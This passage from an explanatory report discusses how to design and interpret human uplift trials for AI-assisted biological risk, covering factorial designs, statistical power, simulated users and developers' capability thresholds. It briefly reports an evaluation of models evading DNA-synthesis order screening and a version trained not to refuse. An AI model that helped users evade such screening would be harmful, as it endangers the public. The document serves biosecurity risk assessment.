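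*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise, and suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions. This can be difficult to test because no novice may complete a task that challenges specialists. Scoring each step helps, since novices who all fail can still differ in how far they get.

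Researchers can measure the effect of AI skill by training a random half of the participants. Two of the largest recent studies did not do this. Hong and colleagues gave everyone the same four-hour course, and Gupta and colleagues tried to spread people with different amounts of AI experience evenly across their groups. Both precautions make the comparison between groups fairer, but they leave the effect of AI skill unmeasured. Vaccaro and colleagues advise deliberately varying AI skill where possible, along with users' tools and their opportunities to learn from repeated use.

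People who don't get the AI course should spend the same time on an unrelated one. Otherwise, the trained group might do better only because the organisers gave it more attention. The AI course should also avoid the biology that the task requires. Afterwards, everyone should take a practical test in which they try to get correct answers from a model on another subject. If the trained group does no better on that test, a null result in the main trial shows only that the course was poor.

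A course on writing questions should mainly affect *q*, while a course on checking answers should mainly affect *f*. Giving the two courses to different groups would show which weakness matters more.

### Different versions of the model

Randomly assigning participants to an older or newer model varies the model while keeping users' skill the same, on average, across groups. If both models have the same interface, participants may not know which one they have, so their expectations are less likely to affect their effort than in a comparison with an internet-only arm.

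METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that used this method in another field. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

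Giving everyone the same task prevents people with the better model from choosing harder work and so hiding some of the model's benefit. A script's running time also gives more information about each person than a pass or fail. A laboratory trial could similarly measure how long people with a newer model take to match what others achieved with an older one.

However, the size of such a speed-up depends on where progress slows. If people with the older model improve very little in their last three hours, people with a slightly better model could reach the same level hours earlier. A 1.8-fold gain in speed therefore doesn't imply a 1.8-fold gain in success. The pilot also compared people working with each model, not the models alone, so the newer model may have helped by giving better answers to poor questions as well as by having more knowledge.

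One reason to compare two models, rather than a model with no AI, is that people increasingly refuse to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more software developers were declining to join a METR trial because they would have to do some of the work without AI. The researchers think this probably made AI's benefit look smaller than it was. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part.

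The same thing could happen in biology. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who would not accept random assignment, a normal and necessary rule. But if keen AI users are the most likely to refuse, a trial will enrol people who are less practised with AI, so it may underestimate uplift.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing people who use one generation of AI with people who use the next. It says researchers can easily write new tasks for this, whereas data on people working without AI are getting old. For biological risk, though, some trials still need an internet-only arm to show how much AI has helped in total. Suppose a new model doubles the success rate of the previous one. The concern is different if success has risen from 1% with the internet alone to 2% with the previous model and 4% with the new one than if it was 20% with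 both the internet alone and the previous model and is now 40%. Multiplying the gains from successive trials is also an unreliable way to estimate the total gain, because the errors accumulate. If each of three ratios has a margin of error of about 20%, their product has one of about 35%.

### A two-by-two example

A *factorial design* varies two things and tests every combination. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign participants to an older or newer model and, separately, to training in AI use or an unrelated course.

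| | Untrained users | Trained users | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% succeed | 15% succeed | 5 points |
| Newer model | 20% succeed | 40% succeed | 20 points |
| Effect of newer model | 10 points | 25 points | |

Training adds 5 percentage points with the older model and 20 with the newer one. The 15-point difference is the *interaction*, or how much the effect of training depends on the model. Comparing the models instead gives the same interaction, since the newer model adds 10 points for untrained users and 25 for trained ones.

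Now suppose that 10% of an internet-only control arm also succeeds. A trial with that control arm and only one of the four combinations would report one of these results:

- older model, untrained users: a risk ratio of 1.0
- older model, trained users: 1.5
- newer model, untrained users: 2.0
- newer model, trained users: 4.0.

All four are correct for the people and model tested. But a developer who ran only the version with the older model and untrained users would see no uplift, and would not learn that a newer model and a training course could quadruple the success rate. Together, the two changes add 30 points. If the developer ran two more trials, each changing one factor, they would still underestimate this effect, because the newer model alone adds 10 points and training alone adds 5, for a total of only 15.

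The example also shows why it may be impossible to say how much of a change is due to the model and how much to its users, even when all four success rates are known. The model's share of the gain depends on the order of the changes. If the new model comes first and the training second, the model adds 10 of the 30 points. If the training comes first, the model adds 25.

The four-link formula predicts some of this interaction. Training multiplies the success rate by 1.5 with the older model, and the newer model multiplies it by 2 for untrained users. If both multipliers applied at once, trained users of the newer model would succeed 30% of the time. The remaining 10 points would need another explanation, such as trained users taking advantage of a feature the older model lacked.

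If the figure had been exactly 30%, training would have multiplied success by 1.5 with both models. An analyst using ratios would have reported no interaction, and one using percentage points would have reported an interaction of 5 points. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results. Percentage points are usually more relevant to risk because they measure how many more people succeed.

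### Separate scores for each link

To see where people went wrong, researchers need to choose a few important decisions in advance and, for each one, score the user's question, the model's answer, the user's choice and the execution separately. Even a factorial trial can't show this if it records only success.

To score a user's question, researchers can have an expert rewrite it using only the facts the user had, then give both versions to the same model several times. If the model answers 45% of the users' versions correctly and 80% of the experts' versions, poor questions account for a loss of 35 percentage points. Experts may add a hint without noticing, so a second expert who doesn't know the answer could check the rewrites.

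Graders can score the model's answers without knowing who asked or which version of the model replied. To record each user's choice, participants can write down on a short form, before starting the experiment, what they will do and how sure they are. The Massachusetts trial had no such record for cloning, so researchers later had to work out participants' choices from their notebooks.

A more direct way to measure judgement is to give participants prepared answers, some of them wrong, and count how many of each kind they follow. A person who follows 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones is trusting the model and shows little ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones is judging well, but both people would have the same *f* in the formula.

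Execution is the hardest step to isolate because the people who reach it with a good plan are probably more careful than the rest. Researchers can avoid this bias by giving a random half of the participants a tested plan before the laboratory work starts. The success rate in that half measures manual skill across the whole group. The difference between the halves measures how much having to find a plan lowered the success rate.

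A new trial could also separate the tasks by supplying working materials at the start of each one, so that failing one would not prevent someone from attempting the next. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of AI on individual tasks, partly because participants chose what to attempt and had to finish cell culture before starting virus production. Separating the tasks would no longer test whether anyone can complete a whole project, so a smaller group should still do everything in sequence.

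### Recorded chats and simulated users

Researchers can isolate the model's effect on answer quality by putting the questions recorded in the original trial to a newer model. If that trial included both trained and untrained users, researchers can compare answer quality across all four combinations of user group and model without recruiting anyone else.

Organisers have to prepare for replays before the trial begins. Participants must consent to later use of their chats, and the records must include images and the model's settings. The researchers also need continued access to the AI model used in the trial. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, warns that a trial can take two years or longer and that the model may no longer be available when the results come out.

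*Simulated users*, language models that play the novice, can hold thousands of conversations with every new model. In the medical advice trial, however, they did much better than real people and varied much less. Running more simulated conversations gives a more precise estimate of how simulated users perform, but it does not correct for these differences from real people.

A simulation of users would be more realistic if its messages came from real novices' chats, with the same missing details and wrong names. Researchers could build it from the chats of half the participants in a trial and test whether it predicts the other half's choices. Even an accurate simulation might fail with the next model, which could ask different questions and get replies that no real novice has ever given. The simulation also can't measure manual skill.

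Simulated users could still make human trials more efficient. Suppose that researchers use a simulation to forecast each participant's score before the trial, then adjust the real results for the forecast. If *ρ* is the correlation between forecasts and real scores, a trial with *n* people becomes about as precise as one with

*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

people. With 150 participants, a correlation of 0.3 is worth only about 15 extra people, while a correlation of 0.7 is worth about 144. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair even if the forecasts are poor. But the simulation would have to beat cheaper forecasts, such as the visual puzzles that predicted success at cell culture in Massachusetts.

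For now, simulated users are most useful for piloting a study before paying participants. They can reveal that a task is too easy, that the instructions are unclear or that a model refuses an essential request.

### How many people it takes

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two arms with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

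*n* = *k* × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant *k* depends on how strict the test is. It is about 8.6 for 90% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level. The tests in the Massachusetts trial were also one-sided, meaning they were used to detect only a benefit.

Before that trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with models. The formula gives 72 people per arm for those rates, close to the roughly 75 they planned for. The experts and forecasters they surveyed expected lower rates, 12% with the internet and 27% with models, which would have required about 115 people per arm.

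The control arm's actual rate was 6.6%. If models had doubled the odds, the rate with models would have been about 12.4%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that difference. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, it would have needed about 436 people per arm, almost six times as many as it had.

The table applies the same approach to the invented factorial trial, without its control arm.

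| Effect to detect | People per arm or group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts trial, planned rates | 72 | about 145 |
| Massachusetts trial, doubled odds at the observed rate | 436 | about 870 |
| Factorial trial, average effect of the newer model (17.5 points) | 43 | about 170 |
| Factorial trial, average effect of training (12.5 points) | 85 | about 340 |
| Factorial trial, interaction (15 points) | 235 | about 940 |

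A factorial design measures average effects efficiently because every participant counts in both comparisons. Someone with the newer model and no training, for example, helps estimate both the effect of the model and the effect of training. But the gain from training is 5 points with the older model and 20 points with the newer one, so the average effect of 12.5 points describes neither.

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each with its own error. If the Massachusetts trial had split its 153 participants among the four combinations, it would have had about a 32% chance of detecting even this large interaction.

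Low success rates make the problem worse. If every rate in the example were a third as high, the interaction would shrink to 5 percentage points and the trial would need about 3,500 people, which is unrealistic for a laboratory trial. Adding groups to a trial of 150 people and recording only who finishes a very hard task would produce several inconclusive results instead of one.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring more than the final outcome. Scores for individual steps, the time taken and the quality of each decision reveal differences between people that a pass-or-fail measure misses. Researchers can also give each person several short tasks and randomly vary the model version between them, then compare that person's results with each version. Training has to vary between people rather than between tasks, because people don't forget it. Some learning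 will also carry over from one task to the next.

As a further safeguard, researchers can check the overall success rate partway through, without revealing which arm is ahead, and recruit more people if the rate is lower than expected. In Massachusetts, where everyone started together, this would have helped only if the organisers had been willing to run another group.

### Three published proposals

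Vaccaro and colleagues' harmful capability uplift framework comes closest to the design described here, with three conditions and deliberate variation in training and tools. Because they consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm, they recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes. When a result is not significant, they recommend an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the effect is small enough to fall within limits set in advance.

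The number of people a trial like this needs depends heavily on the size of the effect it is designed to detect. If the control arm succeeds at the rate seen in the Massachusetts trial, about 44 people per arm would give 95% power to detect a fivefold increase, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues use. The Massachusetts trial was easily large enough by that standard. A developer could therefore meet the framework's requirement for high power with a modest study by deciding that only very large effects matter.

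In their threshold exceedance framework, Gupta and colleagues focus on fixing the decision rule in advance. They tested a model before its release with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning exercises. One group planned without the model, then revised their plans with it on a second day. Another group never used the model, and a third used it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which groups had used the model.

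Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, equaled at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they revised existing ones. Only the radiological exercise met this rule. In biology, experts judged the model's scientific instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the plans written with it, above the framework's 10% threshold, but the plans showed no material uplift.

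That biology result could reflect the limits of the model or the way people used it, and the study can't distinguish the two without a model-alone arm or randomised training. In the revision comparison, the people who revised their plans had a second day as well as a model. Giving the group without a model a second day too would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of more time.

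The two frameworks can lead to different conclusions about the same result. If a model raised the estimated chance of a plan's success from 2% to 10%, the uplift ratio would be 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a serious concern. But the gain would be only 8 percentage points, short of the 10% that Gupta and colleagues require. A rise from 50% to 60% would meet that requirement with a ratio of only 1.2. Success in the most dangerous tasks is likely to be rare, so a rule based only on percentage points could miss large relative increases. Studies should therefore set limits for both the ratio and the percentage-point gain.

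RAND's 2025 working paper on randomised trials of human use of AI is more about practical obstacles. Gupta and colleagues summarise its main concerns as recruiting participants, making conditions realistic and achieving enough statistical power. These concerns conflict in a factorial trial, because recruiting only people who resemble likely attackers would make the trial more realistic but leave fewer participants to divide among the groups.

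### Cost, ethics and results that age

The Massachusetts trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, according to a co-author writing for METR. The VCT cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. The co-author considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and says that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. Giving them access to another model may be straightforward, but measuring its effect requires more participants. At the trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, the 940 people in the factorial example would cost nearly $12 million. The real cost would be lower because much of the expense is fixed, but few organisations could pay for such a trial for every new model.

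The ethical limits also mean that researchers have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and can't check directly whether success at a substitute predicts success at the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on 18 features, including complexity and the materials needed, and calculating how similar two tasks are. This is a sensible way to make assumptions explicit, but the method is far from ready. With the illustrative numbers in their example, a substitute with no similarity to the dangerous task would still have a 68% chance of counting as valid.

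Training could itself create a risk by making participants better at getting dangerous help. Organisers can teach general skills, such as giving enough context and checking sources, but shouldn't teach people to get around safeguards. If the trial uses models without safeguards, participants should use them only on supervised devices. Any wrong answers the organisers prepare must be safe to follow in a laboratory, and the organisers should tell participants about them afterwards.

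Some details may be too sensitive to publish, which makes it harder for outsiders to check that researchers followed their plan. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes keep secure registers where independent reviewers can examine a study's design before it starts. Independence also matters when deciding whether to publish. Two funders of the Massachusetts trial, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but a board without them would raise fewer doubts about its independence.

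To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier human trials. There isn't enough data for this yet, because their review lists nine studies, only five of which yielded uplift ratios, and those five used different tasks. The formula would also depend on who took part in the trials. In the two-by-two example, the same improvement in the model adds 10 points for untrained users and 25 for trained ones, so a formula fitted to untrained users would predict less than half of the gain for trained users.

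The METR author suggests a *continuous trial* as an option when decision-makers need constant evidence. New participants would join as developers released new models, spreading the fixed costs over many comparisons. The organisers would also have to keep adding people to the control arm, because search engines, videos and the public's familiarity with AI all change. Comparing 2027 participants with a 2025 control arm would confuse those changes with the effect of the model.

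It is probably most practical to run the cheaper parts of the study more often. Researchers can test every new model within days of its release by having it do the task alone and answer the recorded questions. Once or twice a year, they can run a factorial trial on screen with several hundred people, because scoring a few decisions costs much less than weeks of bench work. A smaller number of the same people can then go into the laboratory, half with their own plans and half with tested ones. Manual skill probably changes more slowly than the models do, so the laboratory results should stay useful for longer than those of a single trial that tested everything at once, at least until robots take over more of the handling.

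## What each result can support in a risk decision

A developer's safety framework sets *capability thresholds*, the levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The wording of a threshold determines which studies can show that a model is above or below it.

### The thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate STEM degree) make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. A model reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

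OpenAI's High level is similar to CB-1 because it concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help beyond what they could get without the model.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What users must be able to do | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Give good enough help with known weapons | Use that help with only a basic technical background, and do much better for it | A trial with a control arm |
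| OpenAI's High | Give help that novices could not get elsewhere | Use that help as novices | A trial with a control arm |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Do the work of a rare specialist | Supply the other skills, staff and equipment | A comparison of the model's work with a specialist's |

The CB-1 and High thresholds both describe uplift, so a test of the model alone can't establish that a model has reached them. CB-2 is closer to a capability threshold. A well-resourced team can ask precise questions and has trained people to do the laboratory work, so the outcome depends mostly on the quality of the model's answers. The team's judgement still matters because, by definition, the team lacks the specialist who would notice a subtle mistake.

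An earlier version of CB-2 focused more on uplift. It described assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but a model could meet one version and not the other. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers but still placed it below CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. That much uplift might have met the old threshold.

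Frameworks also differ from scientific studies in where they put the burden of proof. Anthropic may add protections simply because it can't rule a danger out, as it did with Claude Opus 4, so an inconclusive study can still justify them. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one, safeguards are worthwhile when there is more than about a 1% chance that the model is dangerous.

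### The decisions of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, three of its most capable models, and judged them all to be below CB-2. Its reasoning about Mythos 5.1 is the most detailed, and the decision on Opus 5.5 relied heavily on that reasoning.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it acknowledged that it was hard to be sure. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable, and far outscored human experts on the VCT. On a test of evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, the model met every criterion for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the results are good evidence of whether the designs would work.

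These tests support treating the model as CB-1 as a precaution, which is how Anthropic describes its decision, but none of them shows that a person with a STEM degree does better with the model than without it.

For CB-2, the test scores and the human evidence supported different conclusions. In one test, Mythos 5.1 received measurements of some RNA sequences, then had to predict the results for others and design new sequences that would score well. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the best of them. But Anthropic considers such tests "necessary but not sufficient" and gave more weight to what experts found when they worked with the model.

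Those experts were less impressed. The biologists gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new.
- It built on whatever framing the user supplied, so weak questions led to weak answers.
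- It sometimes misreported the findings of real papers.
- It gave confident estimates that were guesses, and proposed plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

These weaknesses are not equally relevant to CB-2. Weak answers to weak questions would hold back a novice more than a well-resourced team that knows what to ask. Misreported findings are a better reason for the decision, because catching them takes familiarity with the field. Lack of originality is the strongest reason, because Anthropic found that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort, while better prompts and tools partly corrected the other problems.

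Also, the experts used a version of the model that Anthropic had trained not to refuse. Anthropic suspects this version was somewhat weaker than the released one, which modestly lowered its confidence in the decision. None of the human exercises it reported for Mythos 5.1 had a control group.

*Review of the CB risk determination* also suggests that the RNA test may have understated the model's ability. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, which was limited to a million tokens. More computing might well have raised the score, but a higher score probably wouldn't have changed this decision, because the model already matched the best people and Anthropic relied on other evidence to place it below CB-2. The criticism will matter more if a later model overcomes the weaknesses that experts found.

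Three weeks later, Anthropic made the same decision on Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. It applied the same expanded biology safeguards it used for the public version of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic relies even more heavily on comparisons for smaller models. According to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), it ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5 because the model was not at the frontier. It then concluded that Haiku 5.5 must be below CB-2 because stronger models were. This is a sound way to avoid expensive trials if the stronger models are better at every relevant skill. However, Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, although it struggled to turn its predictions into designs. A developer therefore has to check the comparison for each skill.

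For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran exercises in which teams had 16 hours to complete a research task. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. However, no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

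If 16 hours counts as two working days, the graders' estimates imply that teams worked about 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2 and about four times as fast with Opus 5.5. These estimates are guesses about what would have happened without the model, which a control team could have tested. Even if they are right, they are compatible with the low feasibility scores, because a model can save a team weeks of work on a plan that would probably fail.

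Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants to know what score would have put it above that threshold, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The request is reasonable. Anthropic sets numerical benchmarks for its automated tests, but the CB-2 decision rests mainly on expert judgement, and Anthropic has published no equivalent number for that.

Anthropic restricted access to some biology research capabilities in Mythos 5 and its successors even though it judged these models to be below the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many decisions now fall in this grey area, and proposes warning levels between the thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model removes. Trials that score each step separately would suit these levels better than trials that record only who finished.

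### Which inferences hold

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low score after strong elicitation | The model can't get users past the step tested | Whether users can get past it another way, or with a later model |
| High score | Lack of knowledge in the model is no longer a reason for reassurance | Whether users do better than they would with the internet |
| Clear gain in a novice trial | The model helps people like the participants | Whether they could complete a whole project |
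| No clear gain, narrow interval | Any gain for similar users over a similar period is small | Gains for more skilled or persistent users |
| No clear gain, wide interval | Very large gains are unlikely | Whether there is a moderate gain |

It takes less evidence to rule out a risk than to establish one. A project fails if any necessary step fails, so a developer needs to find only one such step where the model cannot help and the user has no alternative. Showing that a model makes a project possible would take evidence about every step. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 follows this logic, since the model's high scores on RNA design did not outweigh its lack of new ideas. Such an argument is weakest in its claim that the step is necessary, because a team with an original scientist may not need original ideas from the model. It also assumes that the testers tried as hard as a capable attacker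 would to get the model past that step.

A null trial is harder to interpret, and its statistical power helps to show how much it should change someone's mind. Suppose that, before the Massachusetts trial, someone thought it equally likely that models doubled novices' odds of success and that they made no difference. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so it would miss one 64% of the time. If models made no difference, it would find nothing 95% of the time. After a null result, the probability of a doubling is therefore

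0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 0.40.

The null result alone lowers the person's estimate only from 50% to 40%. The actual counts, five successes without models and four with them, are more informative and lower it to about 30%. If the trial had had 90% power, a null result alone would have lowered it to about 10%. If a doubling were enough to make the models dangerous, a company using the 1% rule from the earlier example would keep its safeguards at any of these estimates.

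This calculation applies only to people like the participants. A more skilled user might get correct answers that the participants never did, and a more persistent one can keep trying. If a novice has a 5% chance of success in eight weeks, six independent attempts over a year would give about a 26% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who lacks the aptitude will probably fail again, while others learn from their mistakes. An eight-week success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a person could do in a year.

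Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemical procedures and built a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills alone, but it involved chemistry, not biology, and they chose it because he succeeded.

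A clear gain in a trial is easier to generalize to other users. If people with little training in AI benefit from a model, people with the same biological knowledge who are better at using it will probably benefit at least as much. Users with more biological knowledge may benefit less, because the model has less to add.

### Whose use matters

CB-1 covers people with basic technical backgrounds and CB-2 covers well-resourced teams, but most of the large trials recruited novices. Critics argue that these trials study the wrong people.

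Part of their case is that experts can benefit from a new model before novices can, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer. On this view, uplift among novices is a late sign of danger. A company that releases models whenever novice trials detect no uplift may give trained biologists dangerous help for several model generations before it has any warning.

The critics also cite past cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees. American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. More recently, the people Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work were scientists, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* also reported. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence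 assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that sophisticated users know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

The main reply is that there are far more novices, so even a tiny chance of success could matter if enough of them are willing to try. The following invented example assumes that one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack.

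| | People in the group | People who would try | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Expected successes added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 million | 200 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.008 |
| Trained biologists | 2 million | 2 | 1% | 2% | 0.020 |
| Specialists | 20,000 | 0.02 | 20% | 30% | 0.002 |

Trained biologists add the most risk here, even though AI only doubles their chance of success and multiplies novices' chance by five. But if novices' chance were ten times higher, at 0.01% without AI and 0.05% with it, they would add 0.08 expected successes, four times as many as trained biologists. No feasible trial could tell these two cases apart, because with 75 people in each arm and success rates this low, almost every trial would end with no successes.

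The dispute therefore depends largely on the absolute chance that a novice could complete a whole project, which trials can't measure directly. People who think that chance is practically zero won't be very concerned by a fivefold increase. Those who accept Jia and colleagues' argument that the basic skills are within reach will worry more about novices.

The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed despite its members' training. That could mean the work is too hard even for people with degrees, or that the group lacked a few specific pieces of advice that a model could now provide.

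The calculation also leaves out organisations, which can recruit the skills they lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone attackers from organised groups, insiders and states. An insider already has access to a laboratory and may be able to bypass checks that would stop an outsider. A state's programme may gain proportionally little because it already has experts, but a small improvement could matter more to a team with specialists and advanced equipment. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5. It judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was less certain how much the model might speed up others.

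Who a trial should recruit depends on the decision it will inform. A company deciding whether to relax its CB-1 safeguards needs evidence about people with basic technical backgrounds, ideally including recent STEM graduates. The Massachusetts participants, mostly undergraduates, were close to this group. For CB-2, a novice trial is nearly irrelevant, and the company should study trained teams that lack a particular specialist. A trial of biologists working just outside their field would also provide the early warning that critics want, provided it measured more than time saved on paperwork.

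### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

Any judgement about overall risk has to combine a trial's result with what the trial left out. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to judge overall risk before and after they saw the results of the Massachusetts trial. They included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

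| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual success rate on the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. But with only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups could also be chance.

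The forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

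The institute then asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. This fivefold difference raised their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. When asked to suppose that 50% of participants succeeded at the core tasks, they gave a median estimate of 1.3%.

A simple model can explain why the estimated risk rose less than the success rate. Suppose that one part of the risk, *A*, has nothing to do with novices' laboratory skill, and that another part, *B*, rises in proportion to it. Then

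*A* + *B* = 0.3% and *A* + 5*B* = 0.7%,

which gives 0.2% for *A* and 0.1% for *B*. If success rose tenfold, from 5% to 50%, this model would predict a risk of 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. They answered as if about a third of the risk depended on how well novices do in the laboratory. (This is only an illustration, because medians from a group of people don't have to add up in this way.)

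There are good reasons for *A* to be large. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases by states and trained scientists, and none of these requires a novice to succeed. An attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid detection and cause an outbreak large enough to count. The forecasters linked the trial more closely to novices' ability to complete a full laboratory procedure than to an outbreak. They may also have discounted the hypothetical result because a trial of that size could easily overstate the true effect.

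However, the forecasters' answers were not entirely consistent. Before learning the real result, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with models to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When the survey told forecasters to assume a success rate of 25%, their median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. Some may have reasoned that a jump to 25% in 2026 would signal rapid progress by 2028, while others may have just reacted to a large number. These figures are evidence that forecasters consider such a trial relevant, but weaker evidence of exactly how much it should change a risk estimate.

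Even when a risk is small, doubling it can justify an expensive response. If an outbreak would cause $1 trillion in damage, raising its probability in a single year by 0.4 percentage points adds $4 billion to that year's expected loss, roughly 2,000 times the cost of the Massachusetts trial.

### How long a result lasts

Reassuring results tend to go out of date sooner than worrying ones. If a model fails a test, its successor may pass a few months later, but when a trial shows that a model helps novices, a more capable model will probably help them too, unless its safeguards are better. The Massachusetts result, a null finding about models from mid-2025, is therefore weak evidence about models released in late 2026.

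After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is five or six people, compared with four in the original trial. The 7% forecast seems too low, given how much better the 2026 models did on the cloning questions that Rodriguez and colleagues studied. The institute notes that progress on benchmarks has been faster than most forecasters expected in the near term.

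Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large cumulative change. If every release scored 10% higher than the last on some measure, each could count as a modest improvement, but the score would nearly double after seven releases. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks, so seven releases might not take long. A developer should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the last model it tested in a full human trial, and run a new trial when the difference exceeds a limit set in advance.

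A result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* documentation treats most of the model's safety results as applying to GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model using more computing power in parallel. But OpenAI tested the Pro setting separately where it judged that the extra computing power could materially change the risk. Better tools for users could also change the risk after release.

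Safeguards also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, which range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Most models' results barely changed between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This helps ordinary biologists, who bear much of the burden of strict safeguards. It also means that a trial run with safeguards on might have found a different amount of uplift in November than in October, even with the same model and equally skilled users.

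Users' habits probably change more slowly, but they can also make a result out of date. A null result from novices who rarely uploaded photographs would be weak evidence once most novices uploaded them routinely, even if they still used the same model.
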